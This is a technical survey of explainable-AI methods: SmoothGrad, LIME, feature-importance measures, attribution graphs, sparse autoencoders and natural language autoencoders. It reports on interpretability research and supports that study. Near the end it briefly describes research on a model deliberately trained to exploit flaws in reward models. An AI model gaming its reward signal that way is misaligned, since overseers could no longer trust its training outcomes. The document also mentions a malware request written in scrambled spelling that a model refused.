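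*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear which question the explanation answers. For a weather model, the baseline could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast, and each leads to a different explanation. As with the comparison groups for a refused loan, the recommendations conflict only if one expects a single baseline to suit every question.

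### SmoothGrad and the noise level

Heat maps of plain gradients often look like random speckle. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_n),\qquad \epsilon_n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The user chooses the number of copies $N$ and the noise level $\sigma$. With unlimited copies, the result is the gradient of a blurred version of the model, which averages the original model's outputs over nearby inputs. The number of copies affects only the sampling error, but the noise level sets how far the blur extends and therefore which gradient is being estimated.

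The function $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ is a straight line with small, fast ripples. Its slope at $x=0$ is 6, but over longer distances it rises by only about 1 per unit.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Target slope | Typical error, 50 copies | Typical error, 800 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

A noise level of 0.1 removes the ripples from the explanation, but the model still has them. The smoother explanation is useful to someone who wants the general trend, but misleading to someone who wants to know whether a tiny change to the input could affect the output.

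SmoothGrad can also run on top of other methods, but it keeps their weaknesses. When Kindermans and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients using a baseline of zeros, the two equivalent networks still got different heat maps.

### Changing one setting at a time

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much such settings matter across several methods. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and four networks that classified all of them correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and robust versions of both, trained to keep their outputs steady under small pixel changes designed to mislead them.

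For each photograph, the researchers made a reference heat map, changed one setting and compared the new heat map with the reference. One of their measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. Besides LIME and SmoothGrad, they tested Sliding Patch, which covers one square of the photograph at a time and records how the output changes, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area that, when blurred, sharply lowers the network's output for the label.

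| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 100 to 800 copies instead of 50 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding Patch: 52 or 54 pixels wide instead of 53 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding Patch: 5 to 53 pixels wide instead of 29 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME: new random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: new random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

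For the standard networks, a new random seed changed LIME's heat maps more than any other change in the table. But the heat maps stayed very similar by a measure that compares the directions of edges, probably because both runs used the same segments and therefore had the same outlines.

Patch size has much the same effect as segment size in LIME. The researchers placed a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black background, and the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. With a ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank heat map, because covering such a small part of the ball barely changed the output. A user would have to know the size of the important object before choosing the patch size.

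### What an average score hides

Researchers usually report an explainer's average accuracy over a whole dataset, but Bansal and colleagues found that such averages hide much of the variation in individual explanations. They measured accuracy with deletion and insertion tests and with localisation error, which is based on how well the heat map locates the main object. For LIME on the standard ResNet, the average localisation error was 0.30, but the error for a single photograph varied between seeds with an average standard deviation of 0.16. Changing the patch size by just one pixel left the heat maps almost identical but still produced a standard deviation of 0.12 around an average of 0.46.

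The average over the dataset changes far less. If a new seed changes each photograph's error independently, a standard deviation of 0.16 per photograph becomes $0.16/\sqrt{1735}$, or about 0.004, for the average. Two runs of LIME can therefore have nearly the same average score and still highlight different parts of the same photograph.

The effect of changing the number of LIME's segments does not average out in this way. It moved the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. A new seed changes only the sampling error, which improves some explanations and worsens others. A different number of segments changes the quantity LIME estimates for every photograph. An average score can therefore show that a setting matters, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation would stay much the same in a second run.

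### Whether the explainer or the network is unstable

The robust networks had steadier explanations in most of the tests. When the researchers added a little noise to a photograph, the similarity between the gradients before and after, measured by rank correlation, was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the standard ones. The robust networks' gradients also showed recognisable outlines of objects without smoothing. Across four of the tested settings and all three accuracy measures, the accuracy of their explanations varied 2.4 times less than that of the standard networks' explanations.

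The explainers and the changes in settings were the same for all four networks, so part of the instability must come from the networks. How much a change in settings alters an explanation depends on the model's shape. For the rippled line, SmoothGrad returns different slopes at different noise levels, but for the plain line $f(x)=x$ it returns 1 at every noise level and with any number of copies.

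*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about small changes to the input. How quickly an explanation changes depends partly on the model's curvature, but some explainers produce explanations that change faster than the model does.

LIME and Sliding Patch fit this second case better. With LIME, the robust networks had somewhat higher SSIM scores but no consistent advantage across all three similarity measures. With Sliding Patch, the robust ResNet did worse than the standard one when the patch size changed a lot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust training protects against small changes to individual pixels but not against the removal of whole segments or squares, which these explainers rely on.

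Smoothing the explanation instead of the network can hide a difference between networks. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of SmoothGrad copies, the standard ResNet's heat maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradients. Yet the two networks respond very differently to small changes in the pixels. Similarly, at a noise level of 0.1, SmoothGrad gives the rippled line and the plain line the same slope.

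The robust network was also less accurate than the standard ResNet, correctly classifying 56.3 per cent of ImageNet's validation images compared with 75.6 per cent. Its heat maps are steadier, but they explain a different model, so a user can't learn from them why the standard network labelled a photograph as it did.

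## Ranking features for a whole model

The explanations so far concern single outputs, but people often want to know which features matter most to a model overall. The answer depends on how they measure importance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features and ranked the features by two common measures. The two lists shared four of their top six features but ordered them differently.

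### Five measures of importance

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the amount by which a model's error grows when a program shuffles one column of the table. Each row receives some other row's value, so the column loses its connection both with the target and with the other columns. In symbols, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big],$$

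where $Y$ is the true value of the target, $L$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference, $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. It tells a developer how much the accuracy of this particular model depends on the feature.

Other measures answer different questions:

- Conditional permutation importance shuffles the column only among rows with similar values of the other features. It shows what the feature adds to the model's accuracy beyond what the other features already reveal.
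- Removal with retraining deletes the column, trains a new model and compares the errors. It shows how much accuracy one would lose by not collecting the feature at all.
- Impurity importance exists only for decision trees and forests. Each split should make the target values within a branch more alike, and the measure adds up this improvement over all splits on the feature. It shows how much the feature helped to fit the training data.
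- The mean absolute SHAP value averages the size of a feature's SHAP attributions over many rows, ignoring their signs. It shows how far the feature moves the outputs, whether or not it moves them towards the truth.

A feature that only adds noise to the outputs can therefore have a large mean absolute SHAP value but a permutation importance of about zero. Permutation importance reveals this only when the shuffled rows were not used to train the model. Ewald and colleagues warn that pure noise can look important on the training data.

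Impurity importance also favors features that can be split in more ways, because one of those splits is more likely to fit the training data by luck. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated a random yes/no target and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Two categories can be divided into two groups in only one way, while 20 can be divided in 524,287 ways.

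Across 1,000 simulated tables of 120 rows each, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged about zero for all five features, as it should, but it varied more for those with many categories, so a single run could still be misleading. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct impurity importance to remove the bias towards features with many categories. Their measure is almost as fast to compute as the original.

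### Two copies of one feature

Suppose the target equals $x_1$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. One model averages the two features and another uses only $x_1$, so both predict the target perfectly.

When a program shuffles $x_1$, the squared difference between a row's old and new values averages 2, because the variances of the two values add. The squared error of the model that uses only $x_1$ therefore rises from 0 to 2. The averaging model's output changes half as much, so its squared error rises to a quarter of 2, or 0.5.

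Conditional permutation of $x_1$ changes nothing, because rows with the same $x_2$ also have the same $x_1$. Retraining without $x_1$ doesn't worsen performance either, because the new model can use its copy, $x_2$.

| Measure | Model that averages $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Model that uses only $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Removal with retraining | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
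| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

(The SHAP figures assume that $x_1$ follows a bell curve.)

Someone who read the zeros as "unimportant" and dropped both columns could do no better than predict the average, with an error of 1. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, consider the most reliable check to be removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining.

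Ordinary permutation can also make an important group of features look unimportant. If a model averages ten identical copies of a feature, each copy's importance is 0.02, while an unrelated feature with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.2 gets 0.08. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* mentions a study of gene activity in prostate cancer in which features had low importance because different combinations of them could produce the prediction.

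When one feature is an imperfect copy of another, Hooker and Mentch derive formulas for importance that hold for linear models and squared error. Permutation importance is $2\beta^2$ times the feature's variance, where $\beta$ is its coefficient. Conditional permutation importance is $2\beta^2$ times the variance that the other features can't predict, and removing the feature and retraining the model gives about half of that. For example, if two features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9, neither can predict 19 per cent of the other's variance. A feature with a coefficient of 1 then has a permutation importance of 2, a conditional permutation importance of 0.38, and an importance of about 0.19 under removal with retraining.

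### Correlated features in forests

Random forests tend to give correlated features too much importance. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated a target that depends linearly on 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were not correlated with any other feature. The last four had coefficients of zero. A measure that reflects the size of the coefficients should therefore treat the first two groups alike.

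In 500 runs, permutation importance was much too high for the correlated group. Strobl and colleagues identify two causes. A tree considers one feature at a time when it splits, so it may choose a feature that merely correlates with an influential one. Shuffling a feature also breaks its connection with the other features, which can raise the error even if the feature has no influence of its own.

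They proposed conditional permutation as a remedy. Their program divides the rows into cells at the split points of each tree and shuffles only within a cell. In the simulation, it used only the split points of features that correlated at least 0.2 with the shuffled one. The first two features now scored almost the same as their uncorrelated counterparts. The third and fourth still scored too high, but by much less.

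The near-equality is a little suspicious. The other three correlated features predict all but about 13 per cent of the first feature's variance, so by the formula for linear models its conditional importance should be about 13 per cent of its counterpart's. The cells were probably too coarse to hold the other features fixed, or the forest's preference for correlated features raised the first feature's importance. The result may therefore depend on the cell size and the threshold of 0.2, which are two more settings of the explainer.

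The researchers also ranked 104 chemical features of 310 short protein fragments by how well each feature predicts binding. Under conditional permutation, one feature rose from 11th to 7th place, overtaking two that had ranked 8th and 9th. Unlike the feature that rose, those two correlated with influential features.

### Shuffling and impossible rows

Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation for much of the trouble. Shuffling, like LIME and interventional SHAP, creates impossible rows, such as pregnant men, and the model's predictions for those rows affect the feature ranking.

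In their main simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows. When all features were independent, the three types of model produced the same ranking. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. Larger training sets reduced the distortion in the forests and neural networks, and removed it where the correlation was weak.

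A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The target was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had no influence on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The training rows lay close to the diagonal of a square, where both values are low or both are high. Shuffling spread the rows over the whole square. In the corners without training rows, a tree has to use an average from one end of the diagonal or the other, and a split on $x_2$ can determine which end. The forest's outputs there varied with $x_2$, so $x_2$ looked important. Neural networks failed differently, with outputs in those corners that varied widely from one trained network to the next.

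Conditional permutation, removal with retraining, and two versions that shuffle a column and then retrain all produced similar rankings, and all lowered the importance of correlated features. On real data about hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important by ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when the researchers retrained the forest after shuffling. Unlike ordinary permutation, all these alternatives need another model, either of the target or of how the features depend on one another. The title of a 2021 version of the paper, written with Zhou, makes this point with the phrase "No Free Variable Importance".

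### When ordinary shuffling is the right choice

Ordinary permutation reveals that one of the two models in the worked example ignores $x_2$, while conditional permutation and retraining can't distinguish the models. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from duplicate sensors and the first sensor starts returning random values, the averaging model's error will rise by 0.5 and the other model's by 2. An engineer deciding which sensor to protect needs these figures.

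Even critics of shuffling accept part of this argument. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a closely related measure is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, calls high importance for a merely correlated feature "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that in genetics, high scores for correlated markers may help researchers locate the variant that matters.

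But a model's formula can include a feature that makes no difference to its output for any real row. Ewald and colleagues give the example $f=x_1-x_2$, where $x_2$ is again a copy of $x_1$ and the target is unrelated to both. The output is zero for every real row, yet shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, which gives $x_1$ an importance of 2. The same thing happened in one of their trained linear models, which contained the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$ for two almost identical features with no relation to the target. Whether such a model counts as using these features depends on whether they could ever diverge in practice.

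### Which measure supports which scientific claim

Scientists often rank features to learn about the world rather than about the model. Ewald and colleagues set out what a non-zero importance allows them to conclude:

| Claim about the feature | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| It is associated with the target | Permutation | The feature is independent of the others once the target is known |
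| It is associated with the target | Error of a model trained on this feature alone, compared with a constant prediction | Both models are the best possible |
| It adds information beyond all other features | Conditional permutation | None, if the shuffling is exact |
| It adds information beyond all other features | Removal with retraining | Both models are the best possible |

A doctor needs a measure for the first claim to find out which blood markers are associated with a disease, and a measure for the second to find out whether a marker is still worth measuring when all the others are available. Neither claim is about causes, since a symptom can be an excellent predictor of a disease even though treating the symptom doesn't cure it.

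An importance of zero is harder to interpret. A feature may affect only how widely the target varies, not its average. Using that feature would not help a model trained to minimise squared error, so all the measures based on shuffling give it zero.

Ewald and colleagues tested these rules on 10,000 simulated rows. The target depended on the fourth and fifth of five features, and the third was almost a copy of the fourth. Only the fifth feature stood out under conditional permutation and retraining. The fourth also adds some information beyond the rest, because it differs slightly from its near-copy and that difference affects the target, although the researchers describe the fifth as the only feature that does so. For a perfect model, the fourth feature's conditional importance is about 1 per cent of the fifth's, so a scientist could easily overlook a feature that directly affects the target.

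Recent work tries to make conditional measures easier to use. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes R software that some of the same researchers have since released for computing and testing feature importance. Borgonovo and colleagues propose three methods that reduce extrapolation by keeping altered rows more realistic. Two convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, generate new values that respect the correlations, and convert them back. The new rows have the right distribution if the converted features are jointly normal, which the user has to assume. The third method moves a feature only from one edge of a narrow interval to the other, so its result depends on how many intervals the user chooses.

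### Reading SHAP and LIME as facts about the data

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 42 per cent treated the explanations as facts about the data, for example by claiming that a feature has a positive effect on customer satisfaction. Another 15 per cent used ambiguous language.

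To test such claims, the researchers simulated 100 datasets with 3 to 100 independent features and a yes/no target that followed a noiseless linear rule. Their models were 82 to 99 per cent accurate on new rows. They then compared individual explanations with the true coefficients. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally gave the correct sign less than half the time, and LIME did so only about half the time. Both were also poor at ranking the features and finding the top three.

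SHAP's result on signs mostly reflects a difference between the definitions of an attribution and a coefficient. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the feature's value minus its average, so the attribution and the coefficient have opposite signs whenever the value is below average, as it is in about half of the rows here. Even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would have scored about 50 per cent. In the researchers' loan example, an applicant with no late payments received a large positive attribution for late payments, even though late payments reduce the chance of approval. The attribution has the right sign because having no late payments helped the applicant, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that late payments help people get loans.

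This excuse doesn't apply to LIME, whose coefficients are meant to be slopes. Ragodos and colleagues suggest that with more features, more models can predict about equally well, so a trained model is less likely to have learned the true rule.

One proposal is to divide each SHAP attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which recovers the coefficient in a linear model. In the loan example, this raised the average rank correlation with the true feature order from near 0 to about 0.6. Making the features independent and using a more accurate model also helped, but some signs in the explanations were still wrong even when the model was almost perfect.

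Many of the business papers used mean absolute SHAP values to rank features for the whole dataset. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling but discards the direction of the effect. In a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. A feature with a coefficient of 3 and an average distance of 0.1 scores 0.3, so it ranks below a feature with a coefficient of 1 and an average distance of 0.5, which scores 0.5. This ranking correctly shows which feature moves the outputs more in this dataset, but ranking by effect per unit would reverse the order. In the 100 simulated datasets, all features had the same distribution, so the two rankings would have agreed for a perfect model.

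Ragodos and colleagues also tried their corrections on real home-loan data. For SHAP, the signs improved significantly for 10 of the 12 features. However, the "true" effects in this test came from a logistic regression in an earlier study, so the test shows agreement with another model rather than with the facts. Ragodos and colleagues advise using explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find promising features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed to estimate the effects of interventions.

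## Language models explained through substitute models

Rankings and attributions show which parts of an input matter, but not which steps lead from the input to the output. To find these steps in a language model, researchers study its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between the prompt and the next word. A single number in these lists often responds to many unrelated things, so people can't read activations directly. Several current tools therefore train a more readable substitute for part of the network and explain the substitute. The substitute's settings can change the explanation, as the kernel width does in LIME.

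### Building an attribution graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic use an attribution graph to explain a model's choice of one token. The graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to that choice, and they build it as follows.

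1. They train a replacement for all the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, units that are inactive most of the time and ideally respond to one concept each. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the MLPs' outputs with few active features.
2. They run the real model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed, so each position keeps drawing on the same earlier positions to the same degree. They also fix the factors that rescale the activations.
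3. They add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the real MLPs on this prompt. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
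5. They prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

The first step is a rough approximation meant to cover all prompts. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs without error terms, the substitute model's most likely next token matched the real model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the real model got wrong or answered with at least 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

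The error terms close this gap only for the prompt being explained. For the line $x-\tfrac16$ fitted earlier to $x^2$, an error term of $\tfrac16$ would correct the output at $x=1$ but leave the slope at 1 instead of 2. Ameisen and colleagues compare their substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. This slightly overstates how well the substitute matches the model, because a Taylor approximation normally matches the slope too, which the error terms don't guarantee.

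An error term also has no inputs in the graph, so the explanation stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, error terms made up almost all the nodes for the scrambled words. The graph could not show what in those words led to the refusal.

### What fixed attention hides

Holding attention fixed makes the contributions easy to calculate but leaves out why the model attends where it does. If an output is the product of an attention weight and the content it multiplies, fixing the weight assigns all the credit to the content, just as the baseline $(1,0)$ assigned all the credit to the second feature of $x_1x_2$.

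Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some graphs essentially useless. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt". The graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed a matching "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer B to the option labelled B, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

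### Pruning and the design of the transcoder

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The following figures are for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
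| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default graph shows less than a quarter of the nodes in the largest graph and accounts for noticeably less of the computation.

The transcoder's design also affects the explanation. A cross-layer feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers, while a per-layer feature contributes only to its own layer. For one example prompt, the two designs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78. But a stricter score, the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features, was 0.61 for the cross-layer design and 0.37 for the per-layer one.

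The cross-layer graph may not be closer to the real mechanism, despite its better score. On a prompt where the model has to name the country for Copenhagen, given Zagreb and Croatia as an example, the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph merges them into features in the first layer. This makes it easier to read but hides a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another. If the real model also works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

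People may also fail to understand a graph that scores well. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's papers, reports that about 25 per cent of prompts gave satisfying insight. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

### Testing a graph on the real model

One argument for attribution graphs is that they lead to predictions researchers can test by changing a feature in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would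 give, but the same pattern did not hold when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9. The model then answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

Broader tests also gave the graphs some support. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers made the same changes in the substitute and the real model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The gap between the effects grew considerably over further layers.

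These tests involve choices too. The researchers usually changed several features at once and picked the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, so the tests could not reveal effects that fixing attention had hidden. A successful intervention is good evidence that a group of features affects the output, but weak evidence that each connection in the graph is correct.

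Other researchers can run such tests too. The software package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, presents replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

Sparse autoencoders also produce features, but they rewrite a model's activations instead of imitating its MLPs. For an activation $h$, they compute

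$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a longer list $z$ of feature activities, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to $\hat h$. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ start at random values, and training adjusts them to make $\hat h$ close to $h$.

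If the features were the model's own building blocks, the autoencoder's random starting values should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

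Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, each had 32,768 features and shared 42 per cent of them. Two for the larger Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features matched none in the other eight.

The share also depended on the autoencoder's settings. It rose with longer training and fell with more features. It was higher for an older design that penalises the total activity of the features than for TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

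*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement between runs. Across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time on average, though most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average may be higher partly because the autoencoders were smaller, with 16,384 features, and the matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions.

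The researchers also found that the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Removing them had little effect on the rebuilt activations or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run.

For example, four features that point up, down, left and right in a plane can rebuild any point in it, and so can the same four features turned by 45 degrees. Each turned feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the nearest original. All four would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but none would at 0.75. In three dimensions, a turned feature's similarity with its nearest original can be as low as 0.58.

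The amount of training data has an even larger effect on which features appear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a variant of TopK, 2 per cent of the features matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after training on 50 million. All of these autoencoders rebuilt the activations about as well as the reference, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that another researcher would find the same features.

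### Describing features from examples

An autoencoder's features come without descriptions. In automated interpretation, a language model reads excerpts of text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A test then measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active in new excerpts.

The choice of excerpts can change a feature's description. Ameisen and colleagues mention a feature that helps identify Michael Jordan in one of their prompts but responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Someone who saw only the excerpts that activate it most strongly might call it a synergy feature and miss its role in the explanation.

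They also found many mistakes in their own labels when they could check them exactly. They had interpreted one feature as "the sum ends in 5" from ordinary text examples. When they checked its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Every such sum ends in 5, so both descriptions fit the examples on which the feature is active. The researchers labelled these features by hand, but a language model given the same examples would face the same problem.

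The usual scoring test may not catch the mistake. Suppose the feature is active for the 200 additions that combine the endings 6 and 9 in either order. The wrong description covers all 200, plus 800 others whose sums also end in 5. Paulo and Belrose score descriptions on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts. If a tester draws the inactive additions at random, about 8 per cent of them have sums ending in 5, so the wrong description still scores 96 per cent. Its score falls to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, if the tester draws only inactive additions with sums ending in 5.

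A high score also doesn't show that a feature would reappear with another seed. One of Paulo and Belrose's features, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 but had no real counterpart in the second autoencoder. Still, features that recurred across more seeds had better descriptions on average.

Sampling also affects the scores earlier, when researchers choose which activations to train the autoencoder on. Ghosh and colleagues compared a random selection of activations with one spread as widely as possible. The widely spread selection gave better description scores in 79 per cent of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. It over-represented unusually large activations, so the features learned from it may be easier to describe partly because they represent a different set of activations.

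### Models that describe activations in sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that replaces the list of features with a paragraph of text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into text. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. Training minimises the average of $\|h-\hat h\|^2$, and this objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable.

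To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persists through later training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which different starting points gave similar reconstruction accuracy but texts that differed in plausibility.

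The text also depends on which layer the activation comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. A verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual flaws but not reward models.

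Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more of these settings on Qwen3-8B, an open model:

- Averaging activations over more positions made a secret word harder to recover but made fabricated information easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage.
- Training beyond the first 100 steps improved reconstruction but reduced how often the texts revealed the historical period of a book.
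- A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the texts more accurate. Applying the reward throughout training made them vague.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if a verbalizer always wrote "mouse" for rabbits and "rabbit" for mice, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild every activation perfectly.

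Lek and colleagues checked four verbalizers that Anthropic had released and found that the preceding text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in their output. When they trained three verbalizers themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. These figures concern claims about the prompt, which are easy to check, and don't measure how often claims about the model's internal processing are wrong. Using only the verbalizers' output, another model could still answer questions about the original passage with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy.

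Defenders can point to interventions, as they can with attribution graphs. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ended one couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references in the verbalizer's text to mouse references, passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the real model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. In another case, the researchers used the verbalizer's texts to find a possible explanation for why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and they later found faulty training data that fitted it.

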